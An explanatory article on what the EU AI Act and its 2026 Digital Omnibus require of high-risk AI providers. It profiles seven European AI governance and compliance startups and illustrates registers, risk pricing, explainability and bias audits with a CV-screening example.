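# Founders of European AI governance and AI Act compliance startups

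## What the EU AI Act requires and what these companies sell

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for those who build and use AI systems according to the harm a system could do, and requires some of them to show before a sale that they have met those duties. Seven startups sell software and testing to help them do this: Modulos and Calvin Risk in Zurich, Saidot in Helsinki, QuantPi in Saarbrücken, Enzai in Belfast, Deeploy in Utrecht, and Holistic AI, which began in London. Four of the seven started outside the EU, where there is also demand for these products because the Act applies to Swiss and British firms that sell AI systems into the EU.

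### Risk classes and roles

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the public, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk systems, which provide most of the work for compliance vendors. The rules for the third level are mainly about transparency. People should know that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other AI systems are considered minimal risk and face hardly any requirements.

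The exact rules are easiest to follow in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), where the law firm Osborne Clarke merged the latest changes into the original text. A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product that those laws require an outside assessor to check, or a safety component of one.

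A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which roughly means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics.

Duties also depend on whether an organization is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system at work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer and has fairly few duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk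 system on them. Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider without realizing it. It takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants probably meets the last condition.

### The provider's duties

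Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them by design where possible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.

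The system must log events automatically. The deployer must receive instructions covering its purpose, its accuracy and when it may fail. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, overrule its output and stop it, and they must stay aware that they may be inclined to trust it too much. It must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Technical documentation records how a system meets these requirements. Annex IV lists its contents under nine headings, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 17 also requires the organisation to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design control, data management, incident reporting and accountability.

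The Act sets almost no numerical thresholds for these requirements. Providers must rely on their own judgement and on technical standards, most of which are late, to decide, for example, how accurate a credit model must be or how large a gap between men and women a hiring tool may show. A good part of the vendors' business is helping providers make these decisions.

### Conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to demonstrate that it meets the requirements. For Annex III systems other than biometric ones, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which the provider carries out alone:

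1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation and assesses from it whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the system (a digital marking is enough for software) and, in most cases, registers itself and the system in an EU database. It keeps the file for ten years. No outsider has to review the file before the sale, but an authority can demand it later. The provider must repeat the procedure after a substantial modification.

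Notified bodies are involved in two cases. The first is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A biometrics provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, in full. Until these exist for the technical requirements, it must use a notified body. The second is Annex I, where the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. A recital of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a manufacturer that may rely on harmonised standards under the product law may still do so. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses.

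A notified body reviews the technical documentation and, where necessary, gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests or run its own, and as a last resort it can inspect the trained model. Its certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system.

A software vendor cannot grant conformity under the Act. The provider makes the declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility, and only officially designated bodies can issue certificates. A dashboard that shows a system as "compliant" can be useful, but it has no legal effect because it reflects only the vendor's opinion or the customer's own answers.

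An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not amount to conformity with the Act either. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and vendors often mention it in their marketing because auditors certify against it. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, and that it was therefore not included in the EU's harmonised standards. A provider can list it in the technical documentation among the other standards it applied, but gains no presumption of conformity by doing so.

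### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved both dates. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old Annex III deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

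| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by older generative systems |
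| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for Annex I high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The new dates are fixed. The Commission had proposed tying them to the readiness of standards, but the final text dropped that link, as Modulos notes in *EU AI Act Omnibus Published* (2026). Modulos also warns customers that a queue at the notified bodies will use up some of the remaining time. Most Annex III providers won't face that queue because they assess themselves. The company's other worry, a backlog of evidence, seems more realistic.

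A high-risk system that reached the market before its deadline is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. It is hard to say how often ordinary software updates will count as significant design changes.

The Omnibus also lightened some duties. Small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Smaller firms can meet parts of the quality management duty more simply. The literacy duty no longer implies any particular level of knowledge. Machinery is now covered largely by its own safety law. Article 4a matters more to companies that test for bias. It now lets deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, and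 the article does not require them to test for bias.

### Late standards

Legislators cited the lateness of standards as a main reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirement the standard covers. Without a standard, each provider has to argue from the Act's general wording that its own solution is good enough.

The first draft standard, on quality management, went out for public consultation on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. That was three weeks before the duties would have begun under the old schedule. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on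 quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's formal status to 14 October 2026, after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 covers only how a provider runs its organisation, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. A firm can follow it fully and still not know what error rate is acceptable in its product. The Act's drafting is also untidy. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to the system requirements in Section 2 of the high-risk chapter, but the quality management duty is in Section 3. The amended Article 40(2) mentions both sections, so the intention seems clear enough.

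### An example: software that screens CVs

Take a small company that sells software for ranking job applications. The Commission names CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, and because ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling, the exit for low-risk uses is shut. If the company brings a new product to market after 2 December 2027, it needs the following before the first sale:

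- a risk file covering, for instance, unfair rejection of people with career breaks, recruiters who accept every ranking unread, and misuse of the tool to pick staff for redundancy
- a record of where the training CVs came from, how someone labelled them, which groups are missing and what the company did about bias
- signed test reports that compare accuracy, overall and for the relevant groups of applicants, with thresholds set in advance
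- protection against manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV that pushes it up the ranking
- automatic logs, and an interface in which a recruiter can question, ignore or reverse a ranking
- instructions that give employers the tool's purpose, accuracy and known weaknesses
- a quality management system, with named responsibilities, a procedure for serious incidents and a plan for monitoring the product after sale
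- technical documentation that brings all of this together, in the simplified form if the company prefers
- a completed internal assessment, a signed declaration of conformity, the CE marking and an entry in the EU database

No notified body appears on the list, so the company assesses its own compliance. The quality of its evidence therefore matters a great deal if a regulator or a rejected applicant later challenges the product.

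### Records and measurements

Some of the items above require an organisation to keep track of which AI systems it has, who owns each one, what risk class it falls into, which controls apply and where the evidence is. Saidot, Enzai and Modulos mainly sell software for this. Modulos describes the job as building an inventory and mapping each piece of evidence once, so that the same document can be used for the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

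Other items require someone to examine the AI system itself by running it on test data, comparing its results between groups, trying to break it, or watching for changes once it is in use. QuantPi, Calvin Risk, Deeploy and Holistic AI are stronger at this, though several of the seven offer some of both.

The CV-screening company needs both kinds of help, and either can fail without the other. Its records may show exactly who approved a bias test and when, even if the test was poor. And if a careful test finds that the software ranks women below equally qualified men, the company may still change nothing because nobody is responsible for acting on the result.

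## Saidot, Enzai and Modulos: software that organises the evidence

Saidot, Enzai and Modulos all begin with an inventory of the customer's AI systems. Saidot became known for helping two cities publish such an inventory. Scholars then argued about what these inventories are good for, and their argument also applies to Enzai and Modulos.

### Saidot

According to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), Meeri Haataja founded Saidot in 2018 and is its chief executive. Haataja began as a data scientist in telecommunications, then advised companies on analytics and AI at Accenture. At OP Financial Group, Finland's largest financial services company, she led AI strategy and compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. She also chaired the ethics group of Finland's national AI programme and got more than 70 organisations to commit to using AI ethically, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center,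 where she became an affiliate in 2019. KDnuggets' *AI registers* (2020) traces the company to her frustration with the lack of transparency about AI.

Veera Siivonen runs Saidot's commercial side. Tech.eu's *Finnish AI governance startup Saidot secures €1.75M for safe AI implementation* (2023) calls Siivonen a partner in the company, while Miltton (2025), a Finnish consultancy that works with Saidot, calls Siivonen a co-founder.

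Saidot has raised little money. In October 2023 it raised €1.75 million from Crowberry Capital, Ventic and Business Finland, the state's funding agency. *Saidot*, a page in Tech.eu's funding tracker, lists no other round and marks the next one as overdue. The company has since partnered with larger advisory firms, first Miltton and then, in February 2026, Vivicta (2026).

Miltton describes Saidot's product as software for managing AI systems throughout their life cycle, identifying their risks and documenting compliance, which could describe almost any company's product in this market. The city registers give a better idea of what Saidot's records look like.

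### The Helsinki and Amsterdam registers

Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public registers of their AI systems on 28 September 2020. They were probably the first such registers in the world (Wray, 2020, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*). Saidot developed both, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam listed automated parking checks, a tool that sorts residents' reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimates how likely someone is to be illegally renting out a home to tourists. Haataja also wrote a white paper with Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio to encourage other governments to open registers, according to Amsterdam Smart City's *Amsterdam and Helsinki first cities in the world*.

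An entry covers what the system does and where the city uses it, which datasets trained it, how the city assessed it for bias and other risks, and how staff use its output. It names the responsible department and person, and readers can send comments. A similar entry for the company that sells CV-screening software would explain where the training CVs came from, how the company checked for bias, what a recruiter can override and whom a rejected applicant can contact. Most of this belongs in the Act's technical documentation, but applicants don't see that documentation.

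The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers within a month, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He liked that the cities treated AI as an ordinary utility, subject to the same rules as other municipal services, and thought other cities could easily copy them. He also praised the division of labour with Saidot, since city officials know their services well but often lack the technical skill to turn that knowledge into something the public can use. His boldest claim was that it does not matter whether anyone reads the registers, because the possibility of being watched is enough to make officials behave better.

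Floridi also had reservations, writing that openness alone may not create trust and that feedback needs "real teeth". He wanted residents to have a say while a city is still planning a system, not only after it is in use.

In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that he had praised the registers for what they might become. Both had done fieldwork in the Netherlands, where the government had just fallen over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. They pointed out that the two registers together held only eight entries, all voluntary and mostly uncontroversial. The registers left out welfare and policing, where algorithms have done the most harm, and Cath and Jansen did not expect a city to add them.

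They also noticed that the registers left out a lot by design. Amsterdam's parking entry did not cover the scanning cars that private companies drive through the same streets. Another entry described an experiment that monitored crowds by analysing how people walk, but the register contained nothing about police trials of face recognition in the same places. In 2021 the city removed that entry and one other from the register's homepage without explanation. Cath and Jansen called the general danger "ethics theater", in which a visible but limited measure reassures people and nobody asks whether the city should use the system at all.

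The weak point in Floridi's argument is that outsiders can only watch the systems listed in the register. A city that chooses what to list can leave out the systems it would be embarrassed to have watched. Floridi does not seem to have answered Cath and Jansen directly, but Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, later tested both positions in the Netherlands, using 27 interviews and 33 policy documents. Public bodies did disclose selectively, and neither watchdogs nor oversight authorities found the registers useful. Nieuwenhuizen also found signs that filling in a register may discipline the organisation doing so. This partly supports Floridi, although he had attributed the effect to outside scrutiny. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

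### The registers in 2026

Helsinki's register grew only from eight entries in December 2023 (Wray, 2023) to nine in September 2026. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* lists eight chatbots, one of them marked as no longer in use, and the library system. Several of the chatbots follow scripted rules. In 2020 the plan was to list all of the cities' AI services eventually. It seems much more likely that the register is badly incomplete than that Helsinki uses so little AI.

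Amsterdam instead merged its register into the Dutch government's national one on 1 January 2025. By April 2026 the national register held over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public bodies, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The ministry wants 1,600 by the end of the year. Visitors can look up how the foreign ministry's software supports decisions on short-stay visas, or read Algorithm Register's *ChatAmsterdam*, which describes a chatbot for city staff that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

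The entries vary in quality. The Algorithm Register had 1,424 of them in March 2026, and the impact assessment field was blank in seven of the ten most recently changed. One of those seven was categorised as "impactful". The ministry has asked government auditors to check how consistently organisations fill in the form.

Cath and Jansen were too pessimistic on one point, because Amsterdam has registered a welfare system in detail. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes Smart Check, an algorithm that selected social assistance applications for staff to investigate. What happened to Smart Check matters for all three companies and is covered at the end of this section.

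### Enzai

Ryan Donnelly was a lawyer who advised on technology, and particularly on the GDPR. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, which accepted him into a programme for founders in 2022, he noticed that organisations building AI kept no auditable record of their design decisions, technical specifications or instructions to users. He and the software engineer Jack Carlisle founded Enzai in Belfast in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. Their first idea was a tool that would collect metadata and old project files and turn them into readable technical documentation, which is quite close to what the Act now requires of providers.

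Two years later Enzai raised $4 million in a seed round. Cavalry Ventures of Berlin led the round, and Seedcamp and an earlier investor, Techstart Ventures, also invested, according to O'Brien's *Belfast start-up Enzai raises $4m in seed funding round*. The private investors included Jonathan Kewley, who co-headed the technology group at the law firm Clifford Chance. Donnelly speaks for the company in its funding announcements and in interviews.

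At the time of the round, customers used the software to build an inventory of their AI systems, apply their policies to each one and measure compliance. A new feature called Controls let people from different departments assess a system together. UKTN's *Belfast-based Enzai raises £3.2m for AI governance software* repeats the startup's claim that developers could test their AI against different policies "in real time". This probably means comparing the system's record with a policy, which is much easier than testing the model.

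Enzai has since connected its product to tools its customers already use, including Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to assign and track tasks, and platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Databricks, where developers build AI systems. Enzai's *AI governance and compliance* describes four jobs for the product: finding the AI that teams use, reviewing it before launch, assessing it against the applicable rules, and controlling what AI agents may do.

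Suppose the CV-screening provider wants to release a new ranking model. It would add the model to Enzai's inventory, record why the model is high-risk, and send the assessment to its lawyers, engineers and product managers. The finished record would show who answered each question, which controls they chose and who approved the launch. This is useful if a regulator asks two years later why the company thought the model was ready. But much of the record is what employees wrote about the model, and an employee who misunderstands the model will fill in the form wrongly.

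### Modulos

The astrophysicist Kevin Schawinski co-founded Modulos in 2018 and is still its chief executive. The company began with machine learning tools and later moved to governance. Modulos (2025) announced in July 2025 that existing investors had invested another CHF 8.7 million. In the announcement, the company emphasised the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus has since postponed.

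Modulos appears to take in more technical data than Saidot or Enzai, perhaps because of its background in machine learning. Modulos' *AI governance that runs on a schedule* shows this with sample data about a tool that sorts insurance claims. The customer registers the tool with an owner and attaches controls, including a check that nobody can manipulate the tool through its inputs. An engineer uploads a test report and the owner marks that control as carried out. In August the customer opens a second channel to the public, and two weeks later an automatic test fails there. The software then reopens the control and recalculates the risk.

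The recalculation is in euros. The sample risk was worth €90,000 a year before the failed test and €104,000 after it, because an AI agent lowered the "mitigation factor" from 0.55 to 0.48. The figures fit a simple formula:

*remaining risk = yearly loss without controls × (1 − mitigation factor)*

A yearly loss of €200,000 falls to €90,000 with a factor of 0.55 and to €104,000 with a factor of 0.48. The customer had set a limit of €75,000, so the risk was already too high before the test failed.

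Putting a price on risk lets a company compare a chatbot with a credit model in terms its board understands. But the result depends on the €200,000 and the mitigation factor, both of which a person or an AI agent called Fermi has to estimate from thin evidence. A company will also naturally price its own losses, such as fines and lost customers, whereas the Act is meant to prevent harm to other people's health, safety and rights. If the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects a thousand applicants and none of them ever finds out, the mistake may cost the provider nothing.

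Modulos' other main idea is to link each control to every legal framework that requires it. The CV-screening provider might have a control that requires it to compare results for men and women before each release. It runs the comparison once and attaches the report, which can then count towards every linked framework. When a law changes, Modulos changes the link, and the customer keeps the evidence and the test history. This should save a lot of duplicate work if the frameworks' requirements are the same. Often they are only similar, and the customer still has to check that a report written for one framework is good enough for another.

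The provider could also feed in a fairness figure automatically. Modulos gives the example of a score of 0.92 for demographic parity, which compares how often different groups get a favourable result. Here, that might mean women reach the shortlist 92% as often as men. Somebody still has to decide whether 0.92 is acceptable, because the Act sets no threshold. When an auditor or customer asks for proof, the provider exports the record. Modulos lists JobCloud, which runs Swiss job boards, among its customers.

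### Writing the standards and selling the software

Modulos also helps to write the rules that its software applies. Modulos' *Seats in the committees writing the AI standards* names Schawinski and Andrea Basso, who chairs the advisory board. Both are experts in JTC 21, the joint committee in which CEN and CENELEC draft the European standards for the AI Act. They also belong to the Swiss committee that mirrors the international work on AI standards, and to an international group on how to assess AI management systems. Another member of the team advised Spain's regulatory sandbox, a trial run of the Act that ended with 16 official guides in December 2025.

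Seats on standards committees give these companies a conflict of interest. A company that sells continuous monitoring gains if a standard requires it, even where a cheap yearly check would do, and its people learn early what the standard will contain. In defence of taking part, Modulos argues that governance software is only as good as its reading of the rules. Committees do need members who have tried to carry out such requirements and know which are unworkable, and excluding them would further delay standards that are already late. Two experts cannot push a text through alone, and outsiders can object during public consultation. On balance, the seats seem defensible as long as members declare what they sell.

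The company's work with regulators is harder to defend, mainly because of how Modulos advertises it. Schawinski has trained financial supervisors at the EU Supervisory Digital Finance Academy. Modulos' *We Train the Regulators. Now We'll Show You What They Learned* offers banks and insurers a demonstration of what their supervisors saw in March 2026, and describes the method as Modulos' own. It contrasts "performative" with "operational" governance, and the operational column (risks in euros, controls reused across frameworks, live dashboards) is a fair description of the Modulos product. A bank could easily conclude that buying the product is the safest way to please its supervisor. The academy may well have invited speakers with other views, but the advertisement doesn't mention any.

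Buyers should examine the certificates with the same care. Modulos advertises the first ISO/IEC 42001 product certificate for an AI governance platform. The standard covers how organisations manage AI, so certifying a product against it is unusual. CertX, the accredited body that issued the certificate, is also on Modulos' customer list. This does not prove that CertX was lenient, but buyers who rely on the certificate should know about it.

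### A complete file and a biased system

A system could have a complete file in any of these products and still treat people unfairly. Amsterdam's Smart Check is close to a controlled test of this, because the city did nearly everything a governance platform would have required.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its start in 2019. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can understand. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. It consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and both approved, but in March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop.

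In the first bias test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The team reweighted the cases in the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The Pulitzer Center reports that some biases remained, including one against women, when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023. The city then scrapped the system.

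This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. The bias analysis in the file may have been correct for the data the team had, even though the model behaved differently with new applicants. Modulos' scheduled tests could catch some of these failures, but only those the customer has thought to measure.

Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register is more thorough than most. It lists the data the model used, several impact assessments and the employees who review each case. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the system's end date, but it still omits the pilot's results.

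## QuantPi, Calvin Risk, Deeploy and Holistic AI: testing and monitoring AI systems

Amsterdam scrapped Smart Check after testing the model on real applications and measuring the results. QuantPi, Calvin Risk, Deeploy and Holistic AI all sell measurements of AI systems. QuantPi tests models from the outside, Calvin Risk expresses test results in monetary terms, Deeploy monitors models while they run, and Holistic AI has done many bias audits. The best independent evidence is about bias audits, because New York City has required employers to publish them since 2023.

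### QuantPi

Philipp Adamidis, Antoine Gautier and Artur Suleymanov founded QuantPi in 2020 with support from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Adamidis, the chief executive, has a master's degree in business from Saarland University and had already co-founded a startup called Laneflare, according to Built In's *Philipp Adamidis*. Gautier developed a theory for modelling complex networks in his dissertation, and the founders turned it into a method for explaining the decisions of AI models, according to Theobald's *CISPA start-up QuantPi explains how machines think* (2022).

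The Berlin investor Capnamic led QuantPi's first funding round of €2.5 million, as Müller (2022) reports in *Successful funding round for QuantPi*. In 2024 the European Innovation Council, the EU's funding programme for new technology, gave the company a €2.5 million grant.

QuantPi's software can analyse a model whatever learning algorithm the customer used. A tester can do this by looking only at what goes into the model and what comes out. For the CV-screening tool, such tests might include:

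- **Accuracy:** rank a few hundred CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged, and count how often the tool agrees with them.
- **Robustness:** change the wording or layout of a CV but not its content, and see whether the score moves.
- **Explainability:** delete one item, such as a two-year career break, and record how much the score changes.

An employer can run tests like these on a product it has bought without seeing the vendor's code. Müller (2024) describes this use, among others, in *EU investment boosts QuantPi's mission for trustworthy AI technology*. QuantPi planned to spend the grant on a platform for testing generative AI, which buyers could use to check a product before signing a contract. But the tests find only the failures that somebody thought to look for, and nobody can ask a chatbot every possible question.

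Müller also writes that the technology checks whether systems can pass tests for compliance with EU standards. The AI Act had no harmonised standards in February 2024, so QuantPi can't have been testing against them.

### Calvin Risk

Julian Riebartsch and Syang Zhou founded Calvin Risk in 2022 as a spin-off from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. In January 2026 Riebartsch was chief executive and Zhou chief technology officer. Their expertise is in financial services and secure AI, according to DeepTech Investor Summit's *Calvin Risk*.

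b2venture's *Calvin Risk closes a $1.5M Pre-Seed round* (2022) names b2venture itself and Wingman Ventures as the first investors. Join Capital and seed + speed Ventures later led a $4 million round, which brought the total to over $5.5 million, according to Tech.eu's *Calvin Risk raises $4M to enhance AI safety and compliance*. The Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse has also given the company a grant of $1.75 million.

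The product tracks more than 50 risk metrics. Some apply mainly to generative AI, such as how often a model hallucinates (presents invented facts as true). Others measure bias, or how well a model withstands adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make it fail. Startupticker's *Calvin Risk* also lists regulatory risks, such as poor accountability. No test of a model can measure these, so the customer presumably has to answer questions about its own organisation.

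Calvin Risk then estimates a "value at risk", the money a company could lose if the system fails. A simple version of the calculation might look like this. An insurer's model handles 10,000 claims a year, and tests show that it wrongly rejects 2% of them. Each mistake costs the insurer €300 in staff time and compensation, so the value at risk is €60,000 a year.

*expected yearly loss = 10,000 × 0.02 × €300 = €60,000*

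Halving the error rate would save €30,000 a year, which the insurer can compare with the cost of improving the model.

Banks normally use "value at risk" in a stricter sense, for a loss they expect to exceed only rarely, for example in one year out of twenty. That is much harder to estimate for AI, because the worst losses would come from unusual events, such as a lawsuit by thousands of rejected customers, and most AI systems have too short a history to show how often these happen. Calvin Risk still seems to be working on this. The Innosuisse grant pays for a project on validating AI models and quantifying their risk, according to FF News' *The Swiss Innovation Agency Supports Calvin Risk’s Project on Automated Testing*.

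Calvin Risk focuses on banks and insurers, and its partners include Aviva and Lloyds Banking Group, according to Tech.eu. It also worked with Lufthansa Industry Solutions on a generative AI model that received a seal from the certification company TÜV Süd. No test can guarantee how a generative model will behave with new users, though Tech.eu writes that the seal "guarantees" that models meet rigorous technical and ethical benchmarks.

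### Deeploy

As a data scientist, Maarten Stolk learned "the hard way" how difficult it is to put AI models into everyday use. In Grady's *5 Q’s with Maarten Stolk, Co-Founder & CEO of Deeploy*, he recalls questions such as whether anyone was monitoring the model, how it had reached a conclusion and who was responsible for it. Stolk, Bastiaan van de Rakt, Tim Kleinloog and Nick Jetten founded Deeploy in Utrecht in 2020 to answer such questions. Stolk was still chief executive in February 2026, when the company published a white paper on AI governance (Deeploy, 2026).

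Deeploy's clients include the online bank bunq, Rabobank and the pension investor PGGM, according to Techleap's *Deeploy*. The company raised €1 million in 2021 and €2.5 million in 2023. In 2025 the European Innovation Council awarded it up to €7.5 million. Of that, €2.5 million was a grant and €5 million was equity reserved for Deeploy's next funding round, Silicon Canals reports.

The software runs alongside the customer's model. It logs the model's inputs and outputs and records when an output breaks a rule the customer has set. It can also explain individual decisions, partly with a common method called SHAP, which divides the difference between one person's score and the model's average score among the inputs. SHAP estimates each input's share by averaging how much that input changes the score when combined with different sets of the other inputs.

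Suppose the CV-screening tool gives applicants 70 points on average but gives one applicant 62. SHAP might attribute −10 points to a career break, +5 to a degree and −3 to a short stay in the last job:

*70 − 10 + 5 − 3 = 62*

A recruiter who sees this can ask whether a career break should lower anyone's score by ten points. SHAP can't settle that question because it only describes what the model did, which may be unfair. When two inputs usually occur together, it can also be unclear which of them accounts for the points. A busy recruiter may also accept a bad ranking because the explanation sounds plausible.

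Banks have similar decisions to review. Stolk mentions credit applications, identity checks and transaction monitoring, where a mistake can leave someone unable to pay their bills. If a model flags an account as suspicious, an employee could read the explanation, overrule the model and record both decisions. This is the kind of human oversight the Act requires, if the employee has enough time and authority to disagree.

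Generative models are harder to explain. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers Deeploy's EU-funded project up to February 2026, describes a second method that uses a model's internals to estimate which words in a prompt influenced the answer most. A company that rents a closed model doesn't have access to those internals. Many companies use closed models, and Deeploy is developing another method for them, but it describes the problem as largely unsolved.

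Deeploy has also designed a system for monitoring bias before and after release. It tested its platform with the drug company Novo Nordisk and the health software company Healthplus.ai, among others. The project reported these results itself, and they don't show whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

### Holistic AI

Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim founded Holistic AI in 2020 after meeting as researchers at University College London. Koshiyama has a doctorate in computer science from the university and had worked on AI research at Goldman Sachs, according to Holistic AI's *Adriano Koshiyama*. Kazim's field is AI ethics. They are now co-chief executives.

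The business grew out of their research on algorithm auditing, which means systematically checking an AI system, somewhat as an accountant checks a company's books. The OECD's *Emre Kazim* lists an August 2021 article in which they and Philip Treleaven took a first step towards defining what such an audit should contain. By July 2024 they were writing that algorithm audits were becoming the norm. The company's product now also finds AI tools that employees use without approval, keeps an inventory, and offers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

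Holistic AI has offices in San Francisco and London, but sources disagree about where it is based. AI Magazine gave its headquarters as California in September 2026, and a June press release from Holistic AI (2026) was datelined San Francisco. Preqin's *Holistic AI Inc* lists San Francisco as the location but still describes the company as based in London. The headquarters have most likely moved to San Francisco, leaving London as the second office.

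Its funding is even less clear. Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced an investment in March 2024, and Preqin records another $35 million from unnamed investors that May. Preqin may have confused the company with an unrelated Paris startup that was also called Holistic AI at the time. The Star's *DeepMind alumni raise US$200mil funding round for Holistic AI* (2024) covered that startup the same month.

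### How to calculate bias

Most bias audits of hiring software start with two measures. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply through the CV-screening tool, and it shortlists 60 of the men and 27 of the women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
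| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 60 | 27 |
| Selection rate | 60 / 200 = 0.30 | 27 / 100 = 0.27 |
| Impact ratio | 0.30 / 0.30 = 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 |

US regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The tool passes here, but would fail if it shortlisted 23 women or fewer. The rule doesn't settle whether a tool is fair, because the ratio doesn't account for how well qualified the applicants were.

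Suppose another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 27 / 140, or about 0.19, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool shortlisted them all, the women's rate would be 67 / 140, or about 0.48. Women would then have the highest selection rate, and the men's impact ratio would be 0.63. Both extremes are unlikely, but an audit that leaves out these applicants can't rule out a serious problem.

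New York's rules have a different weakness when applied to tools that score applicants. They compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1. But an employer who interviews only the top ten might see nine men and one woman, a ratio of 0.11.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Since July 2023, employers have had to publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. They must also tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

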